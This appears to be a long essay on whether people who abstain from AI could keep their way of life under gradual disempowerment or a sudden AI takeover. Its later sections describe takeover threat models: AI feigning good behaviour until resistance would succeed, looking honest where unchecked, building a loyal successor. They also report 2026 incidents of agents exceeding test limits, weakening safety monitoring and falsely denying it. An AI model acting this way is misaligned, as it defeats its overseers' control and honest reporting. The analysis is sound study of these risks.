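Traditions can also recover after a long decline. Irish traditional music was losing ground when musicians founded the organisation Comhaltas in 1951. It now has hundreds of branches, and its annual festival draws hundreds of thousands of people. It greatly helped the revival that many older players were still alive to teach.

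Handmade goods are a less comforting precedent. In Victorian Britain, William Morris and others in the Arts and Crafts movement revived skills that factories had displaced, but their work took so long to make that mainly the well-off could buy it. Such revivals keep a craft alive and give some makers a living, but they do much less for an ordinary family that wants most of its furniture, songs and schoolbooks to be made by people.

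### Who decides what AI produces

People who own AI systems control much of what those systems produce, which is a reason to doubt that humans would lose control of culture. Deezer's managers chose to keep AI-generated tracks out of recommendations. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into a moody, defensive character that called itself Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and this material ended up in the training data of later models, some of which could easily imitate Sydney. Companies then adjusted their products to keep the character from reappearing.

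Kulveit and colleagues present Sydney as an early case of culture that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily. The companies' response suggests that owners can stop such a pattern when it embarrasses them, but they have less reason to stop one that makes money. An owner who withdraws an addictive product may lose customers to a rival who keeps selling it.

But culture also shapes what the owners of AI companies want. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the modern Western idea of individual freedom as the source of a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. An owner who grew up watching AI-made films and asking AI for advice every day might have perfect control over an AI company and use that control to make more of what AI had led them to like.

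This reply is sound, but it applies to every powerful person in history. Medieval kings also wanted what their culture had taught them to want. The reply shows that human ownership does not guarantee a culture that serves people, but it does not show that an AI-made culture would serve them badly. The dispute makes little practical difference to people who abstain from AI, because they would have almost no say over the wider culture either way.

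### A thriving culture with little power

A people's art can thrive even when they have little political power, as is true of the Indigenous peoples of North America. Kulveit and colleagues credit modern tools with making more elaborate traditional work possible, and digital media with spreading cultural knowledge.

The protests at Standing Rock, in North Dakota, show both sides. In 2016, supporters from several hundred tribes joined the Standing Rock Sioux to oppose an oil pipeline near their reservation. They brought songs and ceremonies and drew considerable public sympathy, but the pipeline began carrying oil the following year.

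The comparison has limits, because conquest, disease and the seizure of land, rather than competition from more appealing songs, made these peoples marginal. It shows that a culture can flourish without much power, but not that AI would leave abstainers in that position. They might even be content with it, if it were secure. They would keep their music and festivals, but other people would decide whether to build a pipeline or a data centre nearby.

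Language has been harder to recover than art. A carver can learn much from old masks in a museum, but a language stays in daily use only if children grow up speaking it. Canada sent about 150,000 Indigenous children to residential schools, where staff often punished them for speaking their own languages. In 2021, only about 237,000 of the country's 1.8 million Indigenous people could hold a conversation in an Indigenous language.

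### How a minority loses its children

AI would not take children from their parents by force. It could still draw them away, and one of Boyd and Richerson's models helps to explain how. They supposed that each child has three role models and is more likely to follow the majority than a simple count would suggest. If a share q of adults abstain from AI, the share in the next generation is

q′ = q + D q(1 − q)(2q − 1)

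where D measures how strongly children conform. At D = 0 they copy a role model at random and the share stays the same. At D = 0.5, a child with one abstainer among three role models has a 17% chance of becoming an abstainer, instead of 33%.

If abstainers were 1% of a population and children picked role models at random, conformity of D = 0.5 would nearly halve their share in one generation, to about 0.5%. In a village where 80% of adults abstained, the same conformity would raise the share to 85%. Conformity therefore works against abstainers who are scattered among AI users, but helps those who live together.

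Children do not pick role models at random, and parents matter a great deal. Suppose a child's three role models are two abstaining parents and a teacher who uses AI. The chance that the child abstains is then 83%, so abstaining couples would need an average of 2.4 children to keep up their numbers without converts. If an AI companion replaced one parent as a role model, the chance would fall to 17%, and couples would need an average of 12 children.

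Nobody has measured D for the use of AI, and a chatbot may influence a child much less than a parent does. But the arithmetic suggests that a community could lose its young people within a generation or two while its adults were still making excellent music. Filters and labels would do little to prevent this. Parents would need other families nearby and teachers who shared their way of life, much as Amish communities rely on their own schools.

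## How small losses could add up to gradual disempowerment

If most people could no longer earn a living from work, a government that answered to voters could still support them. If the government stopped answering to voters, a public with money and a strong sense of its rights might force it to do so again. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that either remedy would work once AI could replace people almost everywhere, because people would be losing influence over the economy, the state and culture together, and each loss would make the others harder to reverse. They posted their paper in January 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published a version that July as *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

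### Six claims

The argument consists of six claims. The first two and part of the fifth are empirical claims about the present, and the rest are mostly predictions.

| Claim | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it. | Empirical |
| 2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or shopping, and partly because they run on human labour and thinking. | Empirical, about causes |
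| 3. If they relied on people less, both kinds of influence would weaken, and the results could drift away from what people want. | Prediction |
| 4. Where these systems already reward harm, AI could pursue the rewards more effectively. | Prediction, with some evidence already |
| 5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can worsen the others. | The link is empirical, the worsening a prediction |
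| 6. If they all drifted far enough, people would lose control over resources and events, and perhaps the means to survive. This would be an existential catastrophe. | Prediction and value judgement |

*Gradual Disempowerment* illustrates the first claim with coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, because customers have money, which they get mainly by working. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, and when the paper appeared, labour's share of the economy had stayed near 60% for over a century. These figures show that people do most of the buying and much of the producing, but not that the economy serves people because it depends on them, which is the second claim. That claim is hard to test because no modern society has been able to do without human work. Oil states come closest, and the evidence from them is mixed.

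The argument depends mostly on the third claim. An institution that gains nothing from people may still serve them well, as a hospice does. But hospices depend on nurses who care about the patients and on donors with money to give, so we can't infer much from them about a world in which people have neither jobs nor money. The argument holds without the fourth claim, but if that claim is true, the drift would be faster. For example, AI might find more addictive versions of products that already sell because they are addictive.

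### Richer and less powerful

Suppose people receive all the income in an economy of 100. AI then expands the economy to 10,000, and people's income doubles to 200. They are twice as rich, but they now direct 2% of spending instead of all of it. Prosperity could hide this relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues think crime might fall and public services might improve, but they still call the disempowerment an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends.

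In this example, absolute disempowerment would begin if food, housing and energy became four times as expensive while incomes only doubled, so that people could afford half as much of them. Other things might cost almost nothing. The paper describes a possible future in which people struggle to pay for necessities but have endless entertainment in virtual worlds.

### Why one system might not repair another

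Kulveit and colleagues argue that the ways states, markets and the public correct one another can also spread harmful influence. States regulate markets, voters replace governments, and public opinion can shame governments and companies. But the tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

Even a well-meant fix can move the problem somewhere else. The main example is income support. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and a democratic government responds by taxing AI companies and paying every household what it used to earn. Households are no poorer, but they now depend on the government for their income, and it no longer depends on them for revenue. A later government that disliked how a district voted or a community lived could cut its payments, or attach conditions that people avoiding AI would find hard to accept,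 such as a digital identity.

The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in an August 2025 interview that if the total amount of support is fixed, each group gains by arguing that other people's way of life deserves less. The government then has to choose between them. A farming community that used a lot of land per person would be an easy target. Duvenaud concedes that people might instead persuade the government to raise the total, but he expects governments to restrict protest if 30% or 40% of people have no job and plenty of time to block roads.

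In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson suggests a way to weaken this dependence. The state could tax AI companies, give everyone a sum of money, and legally require them to keep it invested and spend only the returns. Households would then have an income that the state did not have to renew every year. The state would still have to enforce their ownership, but confiscating property is more drastic than cutting a payment, and people would probably resist it harder.

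Davidson also asks why the three systems wouldn't keep one another healthy, since they start in reasonable shape. A toy model of two of them, the economy and the state, shows that they could. In the model, people's influence over each has a score from 0 to 100, and every decade each score moves by half the other's distance from 50. A score of 90 for the state raises the economy's score by 20 points, and a score of 30 lowers it by 10.

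Suppose the economic and political scores both start at 90, and automation cuts the economic score to 30. It climbs back to 50 in the first decade and 65 in the second, and eventually recovers. If automation cuts it to 0 instead, it climbs to about 28 in two decades, but the political score falls from 90 to 50 over the same period. The political score keeps falling, and eventually makes the economic score fall too. With these invented numbers, people recover if the average of the two scores after the shock is above 50.

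So links between systems can help them recover as well as damage them. Kulveit and colleagues' best reply is that competition works against people in every system at once. AI companies lobby against rules that would reduce their profits, states race one another to develop AI, and some people with AI partners campaign for such relationships to be socially accepted. If this pressure took another 10 points a decade from each score, the average would have to be above 70 for the systems to recover, and even the milder shock would end in decline. Nobody has measured anything like these scores, so we can't tell from the model which case is closer to reality.

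### Whether those who resist would lose out

The argument for that pressure depends largely on the claim that people and institutions that refuse to hand over work and decisions to AI will eventually lose their place to those that agree. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and more general version of this claim in *The future of human evolution* (2004). He feared that unchecked evolution could gradually eliminate every kind of being that people care about, because minds that spent time on art, play and friendship might lose out to minds that put everything into working and copying themselves. He argued that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

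In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch applied similar reasoning to companies, in a scenario he called a production web. Automated firms do more and more of their business with one another, because they respond faster than people can. A mine might sell ore to a steelmaker, which sells steel to a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine. Once this loop is complete, none of these firms needs human workers or customers.

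A firm can grow more slowly than a rival without going out of business. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and the one run by AI grows by 10% a year while the one run by people grows by 2%. After 50 years, the AI firm is 117 times its original size and the human firm is 2.7 times its original size. The human firm's share of their combined size has fallen from half to about 2%, even though it grew every year. To drive it out, the AI firm would have to take its customers or bid up the price of something it needs. That is likely if both sell groceries in the same town, and much less likely if the human firm is a monastery that brews beer for its own monks.

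Kulveit and colleagues think rivalry between states is a particularly strong reason to adopt AI, since a country that kept people in charge of its defence might fall behind. But a country that falls behind is not always conquered. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has survived, partly because it could count on stronger countries for help. Governments can also relieve competitive pressure at home by making every firm follow the same rule. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such rules could help, but mostly as stopgaps. Firms have more reason to evade a rule the more profit it prevents, and a country that limited AI alone could lose ground to others.

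The claim is therefore strongest for firms in competitive markets. It is weakest for households, which need enough to live on but don't have to grow their wealth faster than anyone else, so a family that refuses AI will not lose its farm merely because other people get richer.

### From losing influence to losing a livelihood

People with no influence can still eat well. They would also lose their livelihoods only if necessities became scarce or their suppliers disappeared, people lacked the money or property to secure what they needed, and nobody with power was willing to provide it.

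Kulveit and colleagues worry that firms would stop making what people need once human customers accounted for only a small share of spending, but a small share alone would not cause this. In the example above, people account for 2% of spending, which is still twice as much money as before, and plenty of firms would want it. Firms would stop serving people only if people's purchasing power fell in absolute terms, or if AI companies outbid them for land, energy or something else that farms and factories need.

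Duvenaud thinks this could take a long time. He expects most goods and services to become cheaper at first, and people might live comfortably for a long period despite having lost influence. The danger comes after the machine economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource runs short. If AI's operations covered 0.1% of a country's land and doubled every five years, they would cover half of it after 45 years and all of it after 50. An economy can grow without using more land, so that point might come much later or never. But if it came, most of the change would happen in the last few years.

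Duvenaud imagines that he and his family have opted out of the economy and live very comfortably in a commune on one acre. The government, or the rest of the economy, comes to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same energy and sunlight could run perhaps millions of virtual beings that seem more deserving. The family is in danger because powerful institutions no longer think it deserves what it has, even though it has not run out of money. Duvenaud says that none of this is inevitable, and that people might plausibly go on collecting a small income from the machine economy forever.

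Critch's production web could harm people even if no one wanted their land, because its machines would deplete resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Owning a farm would be little protection, since a company can pollute the air above a field without buying it. This would also require governments to stop enforcing environmental law or fail to extend it to new kinds of damage, an assumption that depends on people having already lost much of their political influence.

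### Whether the argument needs misaligned AI

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power over everyone else. He argues that if AI is aligned, the people who own it receive what it earns. Even if AI systems were paid wages, competition between copies would push those wages down towards the cost of running the systems, leaving them little to save. Governments could tax anything left over. Leaders with truthful AI advisers would learn early enough that they were losing control to prevent it.

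Jan Kulveit replied that ownership is less secure than this suggests. It is hard to invest across the whole economy when technology is changing quickly, because the companies that will become most valuable may not exist yet or may not sell shares to the public. Duvenaud gave the example of the English aristocracy, which had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. According to another reply, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Davidson answered that such barriers favour some people over others rather than AI over people.

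Kulveit's more important reply is that he expects the AI in a government or company to be aligned to the institution and not to the people nominally in charge, who would end up approving whatever the AI produced. He thinks leaders of large organisations are often already closer to servants than masters. For example, a chief executive who wanted to give up half the company's profits to keep its human staff would probably soon lose the job.

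Davidson asks why officials would allow anyone to build AI that disempowered them, and why AI that served the state would not protect its citizens, since protecting them is officially part of the state's job. His first question is hard to answer for presidents and company founders, who could insist on AI that answered to them, but much easier for everyone else. A farming family, for example, has no say in what the tax office's AI is built to do.

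AI could also be slightly misaligned without aiming to seize power. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described this possibility in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning helps people more with goals they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes or more wealth on paper, than with the goals they actually have, such as less crime or real control over resources. Society could get steadily better at pursuing measurable goals while losing its ability to pursue its actual ones.

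Davidson built his own version of this kind of case. In it, about 20 leading AI companies make models that hundreds of firms adapt and sell. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies gradually stop offering AI that gives unwelcome warnings. More and more people come to believe that AI deserves to inherit the world, partly because the belief justifies what they are already doing. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He thinks millions of AI researchers could probably correct mild misalignment before it did so much damage, and he doubts that culture would change so radically if people lived so much longer that older generations did not die off.

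One reply was that old people usually lose their influence well before they die. Another was that aligned AI might be more expensive or less capable than unaligned AI, in which case competition would stop companies from using it even if researchers knew how to build it. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is how much more expensive or less capable it would be.

Davidson also thinks it could be a grave mistake to keep decisions from well-aligned AI, given how selfish and incompetent human leaders can be. That will not persuade people who want a society run by people. For them, his critique is weak because it mostly defends the position of an elite. He finds the argument for gradual disempowerment much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power while a few owners and officials kept it, even if none of them had planned to seize it. A family with no say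 over its land or schools would hardly be better off if humans made those decisions instead of AI.

### Whether law could protect people who had lost power

Matthew Barnett is fairly relaxed about gradual disempowerment, despite his gloomy forecast for wages. When Kulveit and colleagues posted their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, he replied that losing relative power need not make anyone worse off. He said the aristocracy lost influence in the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily suffer. (Duvenaud's impression is that they ended up slightly poorer.) Barnett argued that people could live off what they own, as many pensioners do, and that the law could protect them. He also pointed out that every individual is already helpless against the rest of society combined, yet most people do not live in fear of it.

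Another forum member, Ian Turner, asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept people out of their habitat. He also doubted that people would keep their property if AI systems managed capital better and so accumulated it faster. The comparison with animals is unfair in one respect, because people, unlike chimpanzees, already have laws and own nearly everything.

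At present the law protects weak people largely because the majority relies on it too. If the majority lost its leverage, companies run by AI would still need secure property and enforceable contracts, so seizing people's farms might alarm them. But a legal system can protect insiders reliably and still fail others. The Cherokee had a written constitution and treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. The army still drove them out in 1838, and thousands died, while settlers' titles to their own land remained secure.

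Barnett's argument therefore works best if the law keeps treating abstainers' property the same as everyone else's. Abstainers whose farms were covered by the same property law as data centres would be safer than abstainers on a special reserve, because a government could not easily take their land without unsettling much richer owners.

Barnett also objects on ethical grounds. He argues that AI systems might have interests that matter morally, and that a flourishing AI civilisation could be worth having even if people had little power in it. This position is reasonable, but it is close to the reasoning that threatens the acre in Duvenaud's story. A government could respect the interests of AI systems without evicting anyone, as long as it did not allocate land simply by how many minds each use could support.

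### Backlash and other brakes

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios leave out much of how societies behave. In *Why do we need social singularity*, he objects that the feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse. People in them seem to do nothing as they lose control of their institutions, although rapid technological change has repeatedly led to riots, strikes and political movements. He adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier generations of workers were.

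He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States and might soften the shock of job losses, while China's government can control both the technology and public discussion of it. Gradual disempowerment might then happen in some places and not others, and one hospitable country might be enough for abstainers who could move. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the countries with the most disempowered people could also have the most powerful economies, in which case the hospitable country would depend on its neighbours not interfering.

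Predictions about AI can change what happens. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička suggests that fear of AI could have the opposite effect by provoking a reaction strong enough to prevent the feared outcome. He calls such a break in social life a "social singularity" and thinks it could come before any great leap in the technology.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect AI-equipped police to predict and prevent unrest. Jedlička thinks they dismiss resistance too quickly. He is right that any realistic forecast should include it, but his paper shows that there are forces that oppose disempowerment without showing that they are strong enough to stop it. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

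How well these brakes work also depends on when people use them. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after striking for nearly five months, and the strike worked because studios still needed writers. Resistance is probably most effective while AI still depends on people, which is also when gradual disempowerment is hardest to see.

A backlash could hurt abstainers even if it slowed AI down. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals". A government facing sabotage of its data centres might treat peaceful farming communities as suspects, particularly if a few saboteurs came from them.

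### What would count as evidence

Davidson thinks much of the work on this problem can wait, because gradual change would give people time to understand it, and they would have AI to help them respond. Duvenaud argues that institutions need to improve before people lose the power to improve them. Waiting is safe only if warning signs appear early enough for people to act. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that could provide such signs, both for each system and for the links between systems. The measures in the first column are theirs, and the other columns suggest how to interpret them.

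| Measure | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the economy, separate from labour and capital | As the share rises, voters and households lose control over how the proceeds are spent | The share rises, but people still decide how to spend the proceeds |
| Major company decisions and spending left to AI | Boards try to overrule AI and find that they cannot afford to | Boards overrule AI regularly and stay in business |
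| The share of popular culture that people make, and the depth of relationships with AI | People say they want human work or company but can no longer find it | AI produces a great deal, but people continue to choose human work |
| The complexity of laws, and the use of AI in courts, policy and policing | Governments change, but automated policies that most voters oppose remain | Voters or courts get such policies reversed |
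| The use of AI in lobbying and financial regulation | AI companies turn growing revenue into weaker rules, against public opinion | Rules become stricter as the companies grow |

Several of these measures record how much people delegate, not how much control they have lost. A company might leave 90% of its decisions to AI and still be able to take them back next week. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question how to tell helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence. Attempts to reverse a change are probably the most informative cases. Sweden's law requiring food shops to accept cash is a small success, though reversing a change in payment habits is much easier than rebuilding a workforce or an army.

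Some of the obvious signs of disempowerment are ambiguous. Labour's share of income can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a few firms becoming monopolies. Rising living standards would not count against relative disempowerment, because the argument allows for a long and comfortable period before anything goes wrong. Its supporters should therefore say in advance which attempts to take decisions back from AI they expect to fail. If parliaments, boards and courts kept taking decisions back after AI had replaced most workers, that would be strong evidence against the third claim.

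## Sudden takeover and whether abstainers would be spared

Parliaments and boards can test whether they still control AI by taking decisions back from it. But people who fear a sudden takeover expect an AI system to give way while it is weak and resist only once it can win, which would make the test misleading.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for a wide audience, that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes month by month how a takeover might unfold.

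### The argument, step by step

The argument begins with AI that pursues goals, meaning that it chooses actions because they bring some result closer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that this requires neither consciousness nor hatred. Companies want AI that finishes difficult jobs, and training it on such jobs rewards persistence. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky describes a security test of OpenAI's model o1. A fault in the test stopped the system that o1 had to break into from starting, but o1 found a way around the fault and got the answer anyway. Yudkowsky thinks a company cannot easily build AI that solves hard problems without also getting this kind of persistence.

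The goals may also differ from the ones the developers intended. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding good results, rather than writing its goals line by line, and they get whatever goals produced those results. In *AI 2027*, the training rewards success at tasks, but rewards honesty only where somebody can check. The model therefore learns to be honest about things people can verify and to look honest about everything else.

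Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) uses "power" to mean things such as money, computers or energy that help many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of aims. How much power an AI system would seek depends on its goal. A system that has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute has little use for a power station, but a system trying to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, would always benefit from having another. Bales considers it an open question whether AI will have goals of the second kind, and he guesses that it won't seek power insatiably.

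If an AI system openly resisted its developers, they would retrain it or switch it off. A system that can foresee this has a reason to behave well until resistance would succeed, and then to act decisively. Until then, people would see the same good behaviour from a trustworthy system and a treacherous one.

*AI 2027* turns these steps into a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In the darker of its two endings, the company automates its own research and finds signs that its newest model has been lying to it. OpenBrain carries on because a Chinese rival is only months behind. The model designs a successor loyal to itself, which soon advises most senior officials. People lose their jobs but receive generous payments, and they trust the AI more with each week that passes without trouble. In 2030 the AI gets permission to build factories in areas where people live. It builds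 around them for about three months, then kills almost everyone within hours. Drones find the survivors, including people who had prepared bunkers.

The scenario's dates have moved. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* used the pace of progress in 2025 to put the leap to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) then moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. The argument doesn't depend on the exact year, but an earlier date would leave less time to find out whether its steps are right.

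### A few people with loyal AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could also help people seize power. Until now, anyone who wanted to overthrow a government has needed many helpers, who could refuse, as commandos did during the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow. AI could do the helpers' work. The report warns of leaders who replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal to them personally, developers who secretly build such loyalty into systems that others rely on, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable AI.

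In these cases the AI does what the people who control it want, so nothing has to go wrong with it. *AI 2027* comes close to this in its happier ending, where a committee of company leaders and officials controls a superintelligence loyal to them. The committee governs fairly well, but nobody could have stopped it from governing badly.

Abstainers would probably be safer under human rulers than under indifferent AI. Human rulers need breathable air, and few of them want everyone else dead. But they may still want what farmers have. In 1930 and 1931 the Soviet government deported about 1.8 million peasants while it took control of the countryside and its grain. Rulers can also force people to live with very little technology. In 1975 the Khmer Rouge emptied Cambodia's cities and made the inhabitants grow rice, largely by hand.

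### Why people who never used AI would be affected

Having no phone or computer might not protect a family from a takeover, because AI that controlled factories, mines and weapons would not need to reach people through their devices.

One danger is pollution and heat from very fast industrial growth. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that AI could freeze the planet by capturing the Sun's energy. Paul Christiano replied that industry would more plausibly ruin the climate first. Either would destroy remote farms as well as cities.

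AI might also kill people to protect itself. Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a serious rival. A village of abstainers could not build one, but he thinks killing everybody would be easier than watching everybody for signs of a new project. Another reader disagreed, arguing that several AI guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. If that is right, harmless people have a better chance of being spared, because AI would need little energy to tell them apart from dangerous ones.

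Christiano considers a war between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Saving a few days by ignoring people's safety would hardly matter to AI as a whole, but it could decide which system won the war. He also worries that weaker AI might be unable to gain control without threatening or killing people.

Living in a remote place would help people survive some disasters. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people are spread across the world and live in different conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no group would adapt and survive. If a failed takeover wrecked the electricity grid, people in a valley with their own seed, water and draught animals might cope better than people in a city. They would lose that advantage if AI took the valley or changed the atmosphere.

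### Whether AI would leave them a share

Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light (the fraction is r²/(4d²) for a planet of radius r at a distance d from the Sun). Some optimists conclude that an AI system with the whole solar system to use would leave Earth alone.

Yudkowsky replies that the same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and that Arnault will not give you $77 merely because he can afford it, since he would also have to want to. Soares makes the same point about energy, arguing that an AI system that does not care about people has no reason to choose between mining asteroids and using up life on Earth, because it can do both.

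Trade would not necessarily keep abstainers safe. Comparative advantage does not guarantee people a living, as the garden plans example showed, and Yudkowsky adds that it does not protect their land either. When Europeans arrived in the Americas, taking the inhabitants' land was sometimes more profitable than trading with them. Abstainers need a lot of land and would have little to sell to a superintelligence.

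Christiano accepts that sparing people would use some resources, but doubts that AI would be completely indifferent to whether they survive. He guessed that killing everyone would give AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources, mainly by avoiding a delay of about a month. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on many causes, including wild animals and gods that most people don't believe in. With so few resources at stake, even a faint preference for or against human survival could determine whether AI spares people. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50% than 99%.

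Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, assumes that misaligned AI has already taken over. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for example because several AI systems were racing one another. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough. After adding the risk that AI would kill people to win, or simply because it wanted to, he estimates about a 25% chance of extinction and expects that, on average, about half of all people would die.

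Greenblatt acknowledges that these are guesses. One reader who accepted the outline of his argument put the chance that AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. Greenblatt's figure also depends partly on AI sparing people to bargain with other civilisations, including aliens, and nobody can estimate the likelihood of that with any confidence.

An AI that cared slightly about people might also refuse to give up even a tiny share of its resources to spare them. Suppose, to adapt that reader's example, that an AI system gains 1,000 points for every star it can use and loses one point for every person it kills. Killing 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion points. It would spare them if that meant giving up one star, worth 1,000 points. But if the delay meant losing a galaxy of 100 billion stars, worth 100 trillion points, it would kill them, even though that galaxy might be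 only a billionth of everything it could reach. Christiano's argument works better if extra stars become less valuable to an AI as it acquires more of them, or if it sets aside a fixed share of its resources for minor aims. Many people give to charity in that way, but nobody knows whether AI would.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a different objection, which is that AI would have to care about people in the right way. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky compares this to a computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time but still needs all of Windows 11. He thinks a little care would likewise be as hard to build as a lot. The comparison is persuasive if engineers have to specify care exactly, but weaker if AI picks up some regard for people from the human writing it learns from.

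*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to the book, lists ways things could go wrong if AI cared about humans only a little. AI might preserve people but edit them to suit its tastes, much as people might remove painful parasites from nature if they could. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for thousands of years. It might store everyone's mind on a computer to save space. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. Several would be particularly bad for people who refuse enhancement.

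The ways of sparing people that use the fewest resources would also be the worst for abstainers. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the available resources, while keeping people only as digital copies might take a trillionth. Between these two options, AI could boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter. Their bodies need about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A farming family also needs fields, rain and seasons. So even if Christiano and Greenblatt are right that an AI that cared slightly about people would save their lives, it might not preserve an organic way of life.

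### Living by permission

Bales describes a future in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI builds a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He calls this disenfranchisement because people no longer influence the main course of events. He distinguishes it from incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build a good life, and from domination, in which somebody holds illegitimate power over them.

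Many abstainers might accept this kind of disenfranchisement, since they never wanted to run the galaxy and a country on Earth could still have human judges, teachers and farmers. But AI could end the arrangement at any time. Bales mentions an honourable basketball coach, whose power over the players is legitimate because they consent to it and benefit from it. People spared by a superintelligence might also benefit, but they could not dismiss it or leave.

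Everyone already depends on other people's restraint, and abstainers do more than most. But a farmer today can vote, sue, move abroad or appeal to neighbours who rely on the same property law. None of this would restrain a superintelligence that had stopped caring about abstainers. A family that it allowed to farm for 30 years could still enjoy those years, but could not promise its children that they would be allowed to continue.

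The stronger power might also decide how many children people could have. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggested it would be very cheap to keep everyone alive and allow eight babies per person, with stricter limits later. If each generation were eight times as large as the last, the population would grow about a billionfold in ten generations, so some limit would be unavoidable. Whoever set it would control whether abstaining communities could grow or even replace themselves.

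AI could also protect people while giving them no other way to live. If it kept them on a reserve without modern technology, they would not be abstaining from that technology, because they would have no option to use it. Sen distinguishes fasting from starving on the grounds that a person who fasts could eat but chooses not to. By that distinction, people on the reserve would be closer to starving than to fasting, even if they were well cared for.

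### What happened in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 support the early steps of the takeover argument. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. METR found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so.

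These agents pursued their goals past limits that people had set, much as o1 did, but with more serious consequences. The false denial is also a small example of concealment. The evidence that they sought lasting power is much weaker. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. An agent with such a narrow goal can do a lot of damage, but it has no obvious reason to take over the world.

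People also discovered what these agents had done, sometimes late. Australia's government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a health-data portal in June. The discoveries show that today's agents are often bad at hiding what they do, but not how many incidents went unnoticed.

Developers' own ratings are more reassuring. In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. In tests that gave the model a chance to go beyond its permitted environment, it did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for an earlier model. However, the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would last outside tests. Companies do sometimes act on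 bad results. In September, OpenAI shelved a model after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

Some employees are less confident than the ratings suggest. Axios reported in November that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, although some thought the problem could be fixed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk. These people are worth listening to because they have seen systems that outsiders have not. But they worry mostly about future models, and they rely more on judgement than on published measurements.

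### Reasons for doubt

AI researchers disagree sharply about whether AI is an existential threat, including the three who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Bales reports that Yann LeCun called the threat "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it seriously.

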